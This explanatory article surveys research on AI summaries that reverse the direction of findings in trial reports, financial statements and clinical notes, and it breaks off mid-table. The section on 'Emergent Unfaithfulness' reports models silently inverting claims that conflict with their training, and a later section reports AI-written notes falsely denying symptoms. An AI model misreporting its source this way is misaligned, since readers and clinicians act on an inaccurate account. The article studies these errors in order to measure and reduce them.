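# Sign and direction-of-effect errors in AI summaries of quantitative documents

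## What counts as a sign error in a summary?

A sign error, or reversal, is a claim in a summary that gives the opposite direction from the source document, such as "rose" where the source has "fell", or a profit where the source has a loss. The term also covers a change of polarity (whether a statement affirms or denies something), as when "no fever" in a doctor's note becomes "fever". People now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise trial reports, medical notes and company accounts, and often read the summary instead of the document. Even if these summaries rarely reverse a claim, the reversals could still lean one way, for instance towards good news, so error rate and bias are separate questions.

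Two short passages help to fix what to count. The first paraphrases a real result on a cholera vaccine from a review by Cochrane, a non-profit organisation that pools the evidence on medical treatments. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) reprint the original in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*

> Two doses of the vaccine reduced cholera cases (risk ratio 0.24, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.65). Adverse events did not differ between the vaccine and control groups.

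The second is an invented earnings statement.

> Net loss was $(12) million, against $(30) million a year earlier. Revenue rose 4%, after growth of 9% the year before. Gross margin was unchanged at 41%.

A risk ratio is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group, so 0.24 means vaccinated people caught cholera about a quarter as often as the comparison group. Each passage is summarized correctly below, followed by four kinds of faulty summary.

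| Summary | Vaccine trial | Earnings statement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The vaccine cut cholera cases by about three quarters; adverse events did not differ. | The company lost less than a year ago, revenue grew more slowly and gross margin held steady. |
| Reversal | The vaccine raised the number of cholera cases. | The company's loss widened. |
| Wrong magnitude | The vaccine cut cholera cases by 24%. | The loss narrowed by $12 million. |
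| Omission | The vaccine cut cholera cases by about three quarters. | The company lost less than a year ago. |
| Null result reported as a benefit | The vaccine reduced adverse events. | Gross margin improved. |

The 24% is an easy slip, since 0.24 is right there in the source, but the true reduction is 76%. The reader still learns that the vaccine works. The last row is harder to place. It is false, and it flatters the vaccine, but the source had no direction for the summary to reverse. (The flat margin is only a loose parallel, because a null result in the strict sense comes out of a statistical comparison.)

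### Where the direction gets lost

In both passages, a reader has to work out part of the direction from convention. One such convention is outcome valence, or whether more of an outcome is good or bad. Lower mortality is good, for example, but lower survival is bad. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of Cochrane's methods handbook, warn that a value above or below the no-effect point can mean benefit or harm, depending on the outcome and on which group comes first in the comparison. By convention, they use the term "risk ratio" even for desirable events, so a risk ratio of 3 for recovery is a very good result.

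Ratios are positive whether they describe an increase or a decrease. A risk ratio of 0.25 is a 75% reduction, and a risk ratio of 3 is a 200% increase. The no-effect point is 1 for a ratio but 0 for a difference, so 0.5 is a halving if it is a ratio and an increase if it is a difference. Statisticians also tend to analyse ratios as logarithms, which turns an odds ratio of 0.5 into –0.69 and an odds ratio of 2 into 0.69. The same halving can therefore appear as a positive number in one paper and a negative number in another.

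The direction of an effect also depends on the order of the groups. A ratio of 0.24 for vaccine against placebo becomes about 4.2 for placebo against vaccine. Both are correct, but a summary that keeps the number and swaps the names reverses the result. Direction also depends on which event is counted. Higgins and colleagues note that if an analyst counts patients who did not recover instead of patients who did, a risk difference changes sign and an odds ratio turns into its reciprocal. A risk ratio does not generally turn into its reciprocal. For example, 10% against 20% gives 0.5, but the matching non-events, 90% against 80%, give 1.125. On some questionnaires a high score means severe depression and on others it means mild depression, so reviewers who pool the two kinds have to multiply one set by –1 first. A "change from baseline" can be the later score minus the earlier one or the reverse.

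In financial text, sign errors can also come from confusing a level with a change. A smaller loss is an improvement, but the company is still losing money. If revenue growth slows from 9% to 4%, revenue is still rising, so a summary that says "revenue fell" instead of "growth fell" reverses the direction.

Negative figures have no single standard notation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires companies to show negative amounts in US financial statements "in a manner which clearly distinguishes the negative attribute", but does not prescribe a notation. Companies usually use parentheses. But parentheses do not always mean a negative value, according to XBRL US, which publishes error checks for the machine-readable version of company filings. A company may print its interest expense or a loss on a sale of assets in parentheses while the underlying data value is correctly positive,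 because the label already says "expense" or "loss". Adding a minus sign to that value would turn the loss into a gain. Companies repeatedly make this mistake in their own filings, so it is not unique to machines.

Misreading a double negative can also produce a sign error. "The trial did not show that the drug was non-inferior" does not mean "the drug was inferior". A summary can also make a sign error by treating a "negative" test result as bad news, since it is usually good news for the patient.

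### Summarization, hallucination and entailment

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source, the instructions and the summary so far, and the software picks one of the likely tokens. No separate step transfers the direction of a finding from the source to the summary, and a sentence is equally fluent with "rose" or "fell".

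Hallucination is the general name for content in a summary that the source does not support. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a paper on summaries for analysts, separates statements that are inconsistent with the cited passage from statements whose information is not in it. A reversal is an inconsistent statement, so only the first kind matters for direction in the strict sense.

Logicians and computer scientists say that one text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and contradicts it if the two cannot both be true. The vaccine passage entails "vaccination changed the number of cholera cases", contradicts "vaccination raised the number of cholera cases", and neither entails nor contradicts "the vaccine is cheap". Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) use much the same three categories in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* They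 break an AI-written conclusion into atomic facts, each stating a single piece of information, and label each one as supported, not supported or contradicted by a Cochrane review. Many factual-consistency metrics, which automatically score how well a source supports its summary, rely on a similar comparison.

But contradiction is a wider category than reversal. "The vaccine cut cases by 24%" also contradicts the source, as does a wrong date.

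Older lists of summary errors also don't isolate reversals. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) classes a wrong verb as a "predicate error" and two swapped groups as an "entity error", along with simple naming mistakes. *GO FIGURE* (2020) has a type for negated verbs, and *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), which surveys the earlier schemes, lists negation errors and predicate errors separately. *AMRFact* (2023) deliberately creates predicate errors by adding or removing a negation or by swapping a word for its antonym, the two ways to reverse a claim with one edit. But its example of a predicate error replaces "work" with "leisure", which doesn't involve the direction of an effect. A count of predicate errors therefore includes mistakes that are not reversals and misses reversals caused by swapped groups.

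### Four states of a finding

A cleaner test is whether the summary gives the same direction of effect as the source. "Direction of effect" means whether an intervention raised an outcome, lowered it or made no detectable difference, compared with a control. Polzak and colleagues turned the conclusions of Cochrane reviews into questions of a fixed form, which asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. They allowed five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), a study of how the wording of patients' questions affects a model's answers, uses only the first four, which are enough for summaries.

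Borderline cases need rules. Polzak and colleagues told their annotators to count a hedged finding such as "may reduce" as lower, and to count both "no difference" and "no significant difference" as no difference. "Uncertain" was for cases where the reviewers thought the evidence too weak to judge. If the reviewers reported a difference but said they were very uncertain about it, the annotators discarded the item. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but anyone who grades real summaries will encounter such findings and need a way to classify them.

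"No difference" is hard to separate from "uncertain" because a null result is only a comparison that found no statistically significant difference, which does not prove that there is none. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* explains that the data are merely unsurprising if one assumes no effect, and that a larger sample might well have shown a significant effect. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a guide for health officials, lists confusing a lack of evidence with evidence of no effect among the common mistakes. In the table below, "no difference" is therefore shorthand for what the source reports, which may be only that no significant difference was found.

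| Source ↓ / Summary → | Higher | Lower | No difference | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher** | correct | **reversal** | lost direction | lost direction |
| **Lower** | **reversal** | correct | lost direction | lost direction |
| **No difference** | invented direction | invented direction | correct | added doubt |
| **Uncertain** | invented direction | invented direction | false null | correct |

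Only two of the sixteen cells are reversals, and some of the other errors may well be more common. The third row includes the error of summarizing a null result as a benefit. This closely resembles what medical researchers call spin, reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results support.

Published examples fall in many parts of this table. Jung and colleagues have a category named "Incorrect Direction-of-Effect", which covers true reversals as well as null or uncertain findings presented as benefits or harms. Their printed example is a lost direction, which fits neither description. The Cochrane review found that surgery to remove the clot after a brain haemorrhage may reduce deaths and improve recovery, but OpenAI's o3-deep-research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, reported no statistically significant improvement from early open surgery.

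A "false null" appears in Polzak and colleagues. Reviewers judged the effect of daily testing in schools on coronavirus infections to be uncertain, partly because many schools had supplied no data on staff tests, but DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) contains examples of an invented direction. The researchers had another AI model grade 103 summaries, then read the 23 that scored less than perfectly for faithfulness. Several of these described symptoms as improving, declining or resolved without sufficient evidence.

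### The reversal rate, and what it leaves out

The reversal rate is the share of claims with a definite direction in the source that the summary states in the opposite direction. Write $N_L$ and $N_H$ for the number of "lower" and "higher" claims in the sources, and $n_{L\to H}$ and $n_{H\to L}$ for the number that come out reversed. Then

$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{n_{L\to H} + n_{H\to L}}{N_L + N_H}.$$

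Null and uncertain findings stay out of both halves of the fraction, because they have no direction to reverse.

The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose the sources contain 1,000 directional claims, and the summaries mention 400 of them and reverse 12. The rate is 1.2% under the definition above, but 3% if only the claims mentioned in the summaries count. A terse summarizer looks safer by the first measure partly because it has fewer chances to make a mistake. Counting whole documents changes the rate much more. When Jung and colleagues blocked o3-deep-research from seeing the reference reviews, 6.3% of its individual facts contradicted those reviews, but 73.1% of its conclusions contained at least one contradiction. These figures cover contradictions of every kind, and the agent was researching the open web instead of condensing one document, but reversals would show the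 same gap between the two rates.

A rate alone also cannot show that errors are systematic, which here means that one kind of direction error occurs more often than its opposite. If summaries of 500 "lower" claims and 500 "higher" claims reverse ten of the "lower" claims and two of the "higher" claims, the reversal rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. The rate would be the same if they reversed six of each. But in the first case, 2% of "lower" claims and 0.4% of "higher" claims are reversed, so one error is five times as common as the other.

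A split of 10 to 2 is just about enough to call a lean. If each of the 12 errors were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With six errors split 5 to 1, the ratio is the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Because reversals are rare, a study needs to check many claims to find enough of them to test for asymmetry.

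Raw counts can also mislead. If the sources contain 900 "lower" claims and 100 "higher" ones, and the model reverses 2% of each, it makes 18 errors in one direction and 2 in the other, even though its error rate is the same in both. The comparison therefore has to be between rates.

Counting sign errors only by direction can hide a bias in valence, meaning whether a result is good or bad. Suppose six summaries turn higher mortality into lower mortality and six turn lower survival into higher survival. The errors are split evenly by direction, but all twelve turn a harm into a benefit. Testing for optimism therefore requires recording what the outcome was as well as whether it went up or down.

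### What a reversal costs the reader

A summary that omits a detail leaves readers roughly where they started on that point, and they may notice the gap and look it up. If it gets the size of an effect wrong, they usually still learn the right direction. If it reverses the direction, they get a false belief and a reason to act on it. Leaving out a fatal side effect can do as much damage as any reversal, though. But in medicine, the direction of an effect is often the main thing a doctor takes from the evidence, as Jung and colleagues point out. A conclusion with the direction wrong can look as fluent and well grounded as a correct one.

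In January, The Guardian (2026) reported that one of Google's AI summaries had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts told the newspaper that this was the exact opposite of the right advice and might raise patients' risk of dying. According to Search Engine Journal, Google disputed the reporting and said that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots. These summaries draw on web pages, so the advice could have been a sign error or an accurate summary of a page that was wrong, and a patient reading it would have had no way to tell which.

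## Why would a language model reverse a claim?

A language model could reverse a finding in a summary for two reasons. It can mishandle a negation, so that "did not reduce deaths" becomes "reduced deaths". It can also write what its training made likely instead of what the document says, for example that a familiar drug helped patients when the trial found that it harmed them. Researchers have studied both causes closely, but mostly with short questions, which are a different task from summarizing.

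### Early models that ignored "not"

The first evidence that language models can ignore negation came from models such as BERT, released by Google in 2018, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. If such a model ignores negation, it completes "A robin is not a ___" with "bird", as it would if the "not" were missing. *What BERT Is Not* (Ettinger, 2020) and *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2020) both found models insensitive to negation, according to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026). Kassner and Schütze argued that training on raw text does not teach negation well enough. Later studies found that some models of this type respond to "not" when the sentence gives them enough context.

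Chatbots are built on models that generate text rather than fill gaps, and these models also had trouble with negation. Truong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks (reviewed in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026). The models often failed to detect a negation, missed what negative words meant and could not reason with them. Larger models were no more accurate, and sometimes less. Only instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, eased the problem. García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) built a test of about 400,000 sentences and found that models relied on superficial cues. Extra training on negated sentences improved the scores but did not fully solve the problem.

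### Negated questions in 2026

Instruction tuning has since become standard and models have improved at most other tasks, but they still make mistakes with "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions that differ only by a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They made 105,048 pairs from six existing question sets, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". They scored a negated question only if the model had answered the original correctly. A model that knows the capital is Madrid should easily be able to name another city.

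In 37% to 71% of these cases, the models gave the original answer again. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. Larger models now seem to do this less often, at least in one family. Google's Gemma 3 repeated its answer in 61% of cases at 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion. The pattern in 2023 was the opposite, though the tests differ.

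Models also repeated their original answer more often when they had assigned it a higher probability. A strong prediction of "Madrid" makes a model more likely to miss the "not".

These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary text. Hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model may treat it as a mistyped version of the usual question. Yoon and colleagues used an AI model to check that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but told it to ignore how natural they sounded.

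The wording of a negation can matter as much as its presence. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models short logic problems about words such as "probably" and "must". A typical problem says that Savir must be at the party, then asks whether it is incorrect that Savir will probably be there. The right answer is no. They also wrote versions of some questions with "not correct" instead of "incorrect", or "not valid" instead of "invalid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the negative prefix and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

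A score of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, so the model must have interpreted the "not" questions differently than intended. It answered yes to 84.5% of them, compared with 23.5% of the prefix questions, probably because "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" sounds like a request for agreement. Hasan and colleagues call the form ambiguous. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it. Many models tended to answer yes or no regardless of the question. Even without negation, only 10 of the 29 beat chance on both the questions where yes was right and those where no was right. The 18.7-point gap is therefore better evidence of how models answer loaded questions than of how they would summarize "the drug was not effective".

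A summarizer also has to work out which part of a sentence a negation applies to, which linguists call the negation's scope. In "the drug did not lower blood pressure but shortened hospital stays", the "not" covers only the first half. A model that applies it to both halves misses the shorter hospital stays, and one that applies it only to the second half gets both findings wrong. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested scope on 1,078 sentences from real reviews, giving two small models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, ten worked examples and no instructions.

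Qwen3-4B copied out the negated words correctly in 76% of sentences. It scored 70% when it had to put brackets around the same words, 33% when it had to give only the last of them, and zero when it had to mark them with a string of zeros and ones. GPT-J-6B also scored zero in the zeros-and-ones format and did worse than Qwen3-4B in the others. On the easier task of finding the negation word itself, neither model beat a simple baseline's 64.7%. The spread from 76% to zero on identical sentences means these scores depend heavily on whether a small model can learn an output format from examples, so they are a poor guide to larger models writing ordinary prose.

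### What happens inside a model that reads "not"

A model that answers a negated question wrongly may have failed to process the "not", or it may have processed it but another influence overrode it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of six open-weight models (models anyone can download and inspect) to find out which happens.

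These models pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and other units transform what has arrived. The probabilities for the next token come from scores called logits, where higher means more probable. Zhou and colleagues wrote 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same words with "not". For each pair they chose one answer that fits the plain prompt, here "frog", and one that fits the negated prompt, say "dog". Let $P_+$ be the plain prompt and $P_-$ the negated one, and let $m(P)$ be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". The model gets the negated prompt right if

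$$m(P_-) > 0,$$

and it is sensitive to the negation if

$$m(P_-) > m(P_+).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "frog" scores 12 and "dog" scores 6 after the plain prompt, while "frog" scores 10 and "dog" scores 9 after the negated prompt. The "not" has reduced the lead of "frog" from 6 to 1, but "frog" still scores higher.

The six models got 92% to 97% of the plain prompts right but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs, but in about half the cases the shift was too small to change the answer.

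To find what was keeping the scores low, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention in the later layers. They forced every attention head from a chosen layer upwards to attend only to the current token and the first token of the text, which carries no meaning and is where a head mostly attends when it isn't needed. The heads could then no longer bring in information from other words, while the rest of the network ran as usual. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69% (from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral 7B), and accuracy on plain prompts barely changed.

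The disabled heads seem to work by association. They raise the score of "frog" because it goes with "amphibian", whether or not a "not" comes first. OLMo 2, a model with public snapshots from its training, shows how this could arise. Its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training and then partly recovered, as if it had learned the association before it learned to overrule it. This shortcut explains only part of the failure, since about a third of negated prompts still came out wrong with the late heads disabled, even at the best layer for each model.

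Zhou and colleagues also asked how a model computes "not Y" when it succeeds. It could use suppression, raising the scores of animals in general and then pushing down the amphibians. Or it could use construction, building an internal representation of "not an amphibian" that favours mammals directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the process runs roughly like this:

1. In the early layers, attention carries the "not" to the position of the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell from that position alone, almost perfectly, whether the phrase is negated.
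2. Around layer 14, attention heads carry the combined "not Y" to the end of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer. The researchers translated the output of these heads into words. For "not gas" the output favoured "solid", and for "not in Asia" it favoured "America". They found such constructed alternatives in more than 80% of examples.
3. The same heads push down words for the negated concept itself, but the researchers saw this in only a little over 30% of examples.
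4. Units in later layers turn the constructed idea into a specific answer.
5. Meanwhile, heads around layer 17 pull the scores back towards the association.

Construction is therefore the main mechanism, and it may itself introduce errors. "Not gas" covers both liquids and solids, but the model's output favored a single contrasting word. If a model did the same with "sales did not fall", it would write "rose", when sales may have been flat. This is only a guess, because Zhou and colleagues did not test words for direction.

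Yoon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. When the model succeeds, attention heads that retrieve the original answer attend less to the word that triggers it. In Gemma 3 12B, one such head's attention to the trigger word fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to a competing shortcut, while Yoon and colleagues think the correction itself is too weak. The two accounts could both be true, and in both the model detects the "not".

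If the correction is too weak, training should be able to strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to shift its scores more when a question was negated, and most where it was most confident in the original answer. On question sets it hadn't trained on, it changed its answer for 85% of negated questions, up from 47%. Its average on four general benchmarks fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. So the failure isn't built into the design of these models.

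### From negated questions to summaries

None of these experiments tested summarization, which is easier in one respect. To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model has to produce something other than the answer it learned. To summarize "the drug did not reduce deaths", it can copy the words. Models tend to stay close to their sources. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human-written lay summaries of research papers with those of five models, checking each claim against the paper alone, and reports that the human summaries scored lower than all five models' summaries. This was partly because the human writers added accurate background that the paper did not contain, so the result shows closeness to the source more than correctness.

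The problem persists even when the model can see the evidence. Some of the questions from Yoon and colleagues came with a picture, such as "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the original answer in 26% of cases on one set of picture questions and 31% on another. A further set was about family ties among invented people, which a model can't have memorized. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the original answer in 33% of those cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 61%. But in all of these tests the "not" was in the question, whereas in summarization it is in the source. The closest match in summarization is probably a heavily condensed summary, where the model has to restate a negated finding in new words, or a case where the "not" is far from the words it governs.

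The experiments are more useful for predicting the direction of errors. Models are far more likely to drop a "not" than to add one, as the gap between plain and negated prompts shows, so errors from this cause should turn denials into assertions. How that changes a finding depends on what the source denied.

| Source | Summary that loses the negation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has no fever. | The patient has a fever. | Polarity reversed |
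| The drug did not reduce deaths. | The drug reduced deaths. | Null result becomes a benefit |
| The drug did not increase bleeding. | The drug increased bleeding. | Null result becomes a harm |
| The new drug was not inferior to the old one. | The new drug was inferior. | Success becomes a failure |
| Revenue fell. | (no negation to lose) | No error from this cause |

Dropping a "not" makes a trial look better only if the original statement was that the treatment did not help. It also causes few strict reversals of direction, because writers rarely need a negation to say that something rose or fell. A dropped "not" cannot explain a summary that turns "revenue fell" into "revenue rose".

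### When the document contradicts what the model learned

One possible cause is the model's expectations, which can reverse a claim even when it contains no negation. Training gives a model answers it can produce without any document, which researchers call its prior. When a document contradicts the prior, the model can draw on either one for its next word. Early studies disagreed about which has more influence. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models strongly favored what they had learned in training, even after the researchers had swapped facts in the text. Xie and colleagues (2023) found that models could favor either source, depending on how the text presented the information.

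In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured more finely when a model follows a document that contradicts its own answer. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They asked each question without a document, then with a document that contained the answer, then with altered versions of that document. For numerical answers other than dates, they multiplied the true value by factors from 0.1 to 10. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 30 when shown the real document, which said 30, and 45 when shown a version that said 45. When the document said 3, 12 or 300, it answered 20 again.

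In general, the further a document's value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model used it. The model also used the document less when it had been more confident in its answer beforehand. Both results suggest that models are more likely to reverse surprising findings. The table below complicates that conclusion. It gives the share of cases in which each model kept its own answer.

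| Model (2024) | Document right, model wrong | Document wrong, model right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 7.4% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3 | 4.1% | 20.8% |

Wu and colleagues were testing question-answering systems, so they wanted a model to overrule a document that was wrong. A summarizer should always report what the document says, even when it is wrong, because a reader who wants to check a dubious document needs to know exactly what it claims. By that standard, Claude Opus, the best of the six models in *ClashEval*, would be the least faithful.

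But a real and surprising trial result belongs in the first column, because the document is right and the model's expectation is wrong. In those cases, the models kept their own answer only 4% to 7% of the time. This may be partly because they often had low confidence in those wrong answers, many of which concerned obscure facts. A confident mistake about a well-known drug could be harder to correct. *ClashEval* also tested altered values, such as a dose of 45 mg instead of 30 mg, and did not test whether models change "raised" to "lowered".

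Later experiments also found that models usually follow the document. *ConflictBank* (2024), a set of 533,000 claim-evidence pairs, found that models were very receptive to outside evidence but favored evidence consistent with what they had already learned, according to the summary in *MillStone* (2025). Plausible conflicts also confused them more than plain factual errors did.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, found much the same in five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions in psychology, economics and health and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Then they showed each model an encyclopedia-style article arguing for a wrong answer. The models adopted the article's answer in most cases. They did so most often in psychology, where they also flagged a conflict least often. But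 the models mostly kept their own answers on an older test, *FaithEval*, whose documents make blatantly false claims. So a conflict alone does not make a model overrule a document. The claim apparently also has to look implausible, and most surprising research results look less implausible than the claims in *FaithEval*.

### Summaries of claims that a model rejects

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, ran this kind of experiment on summaries themselves. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the claim. In one pair, the study concludes either that babies should sleep on their backs, which lowers the risk of sudden infant death, or that they sleep best and most safely on their stomachs. Each model had to summarize each document in one sentence.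 A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, and it could add a separate note saying that the claim was wrong. The measure is

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{faithful}_{\text{agree}} - \text{faithful}_{\text{conflict}},$$

where the two terms are the percentages of faithful summaries when the claim agrees with what the model learned and when it conflicts. A model that simply reports its source would score zero.

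All 22 models and training stages were less faithful when summarizing documents that conflicted with what they had learned. With a plain request for a summary, the gap in faithfulness between conflicting and other documents ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and was faithful to only two thirds of the conflicting documents. Larger models did worse, with a gap of 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Increasing a model's size may therefore make it better at handling negation but worse at reporting claims it has learned to reject.

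An unfaithful summary can reverse a claim, but it can also refuse to summarize it, weaken it, or call it false. Zahraei and colleagues separately counted "silent inversions", in which the summary states the opposite of the claim without any sign of a change. This category is slightly wider than sign errors because it includes correcting a wrong sum. On documents with dangerous, pseudoscientific or prejudiced claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and silently inverted the claim only 1.3%. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, silently inverted it 46.9% of the time. This difference matters more to a reader than the overall gap, because a silent inversion is harder to notice than a refusal.

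Tulu 3's developers have published versions of the model from different stages of its training, and comparing them helps to show where the inversions come from. The 70-billion-parameter model inverted 6.2% of these claims after training on example answers, and 46.9% after the next stage, direct preference optimization. That method trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, making the preferred answer more likely. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that a faithful summary of a harmful claim is often the rejected answer because it repeats something harmful. When they rebuilt the pairs so that faithful summaries were preferred, the overall gap in a model they had trained themselves fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

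Safety training explains only part of the effect, since the models also altered false claims about mathematics and ordinary facts. In another run, removing the safety examples made the model 7.5 points more faithful on the dangerous and prejudiced claims but narrowed the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. A firm expectation about the answer does seem necessary. On contested political, moral and scientific questions, where models have no settled answer, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time with the plain request.

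Telling the model to report only what the document states produced a median improvement of 8.8 points across fifteen models, but five of them got worse. One of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported the claim with a disclaimer, which the new instruction forbade. Asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason step by step before answering widened its gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

Models reversed claims much less often when summarizing real documents. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarize 328 health-misinformation posts. With a plain request, 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, but nearly all of those softened the claim. Across these runs and those with step-by-step reasoning, only 2 of 4,592 responses silently reversed it. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the difference to style, because the posts assert their claims less forcefully than the made-up studies did. The posts also differ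 in subject and length, so style may not be the only reason.

### Do models reverse surprising results most?

When experiments change only the claim, models misreport the unexpected version more often. But the effect is strongest for claims that are false, offensive or dangerous, which are rare in trial reports. Unexpected trial findings are more likely to be surprising but plausible, such as a standard operation working no better than physiotherapy, or a common supplement raising the risk of a fracture. Luo and colleagues found that models follow the document when its claims are of this kind.

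Trial reports do share the made-up studies' formal, confident tone of an institution announcing a result. If tone determines whether a model silently inverts a claim or softens it, then the rate of 2 in 4,592 from informal posts underestimates the risk for medicine, and the 46.9% from Tulu 3 greatly overestimates it. The true rate for surprising trial results is probably much closer to the first figure, because their content is much less likely to trigger behavior learned in safety training.

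Reversals from this cause would lean towards the accepted view of a treatment, whether that view is favourable or not. A model would tend to report a harm as a benefit if it has learned that the drug works, and a benefit as no effect if it has learned that the folk remedy is useless. In a study that included both kinds of treatment, even counting how many reversals made the results look better or worse could miss this bias.

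To separate these causes, researchers could take real trial abstracts, make a second version of each with the direction of the result switched, and have a model summarize both. Reversals that come from careless handling of words should be about equally common in the two versions, while those that come from expectation should be more common in the version with the more surprising result. Researchers would need about 2,300 abstracts in each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between reversal rates of 1% and 2%.

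## How often do summaries of consultations and medical records reverse a finding?

A model that writes up a consultation can reverse any of the many yes-or-no answers in it, such as those about fever, allergies or smoking. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked AI-written notes sentence by sentence and found that about one in 230 negated something from the consultation.

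### Fifty-six negations in 450 notes

The team ran 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, which gave 450 notes. Most of the consultations came from PriMock57, a public set of mock appointments between real clinicians and actors playing patients. Fifty doctors took part. Two of them checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The doctors classed 82 of these as fabrications, 56 as negations, 33 as mixed-up contexts and 20 as invented causes.

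Negations therefore made up 56 of 12,999 sentences, or 0.43%. The average note had 29 sentences, so there was about one negation for every eight notes. At most 56 of the 450 notes (12.4%) contained a negation, and fewer did if some notes had several.

The 0.43% is a share of all sentences, including many, such as "follow up in four weeks", that have no yes-or-no finding to reverse, so it is not a reversal rate as defined earlier. If a third of the sentences had such a finding, the rate among those would be about 1.3%.

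The figure also combines very different experiments. In one, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. Another, experiment 5, produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, and the team judged its method too error-prone to use. The AI-written notes came from GPT-4-32k-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the rate is a poor guide to current models. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which was using the experiments to improve its note-writing product.

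Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. They considered negations the most worrying type. Most negations were in the plan, the part of the note that lists next steps for colleagues and patients.

### Reversed answers and invented denials

They define a negation as a sentence that "negates a clinically relevant fact". One note contained the line "No other significant symptoms" although the patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot. According to another, a patient had never been in hospital, although she had gone there because of a peanut allergy. The doctors graded the first error major and the second minor.

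Denying something that nobody mentioned is a different error from reversing a finding. One note said that the patient had no stiffness in the joints, but the consultation had covered only the neck. A later doctor might wrongly believe that somebody had checked the other joints. The team classified this error as fabrication, so the 56 negations should mostly be real contradictions. Some are partly omissions, though. One note left out two symptoms and then ruled them out with the stock phrase "No other significant symptoms".

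In both examples, the summary denies something the source affirms. The experiments on negated questions would suggest the opposite error, since models in those experiments tended to drop a "not". The definition may explain some of this difference, because a summary that changed "no fever" to "fever" could have been counted as a fabrication.

### What changed the number of errors

Asgari and colleagues changed the model's instructions between experiments. The table shows four of the experiments, each with 25 notes.

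| Experiment | How the model wrote the note | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
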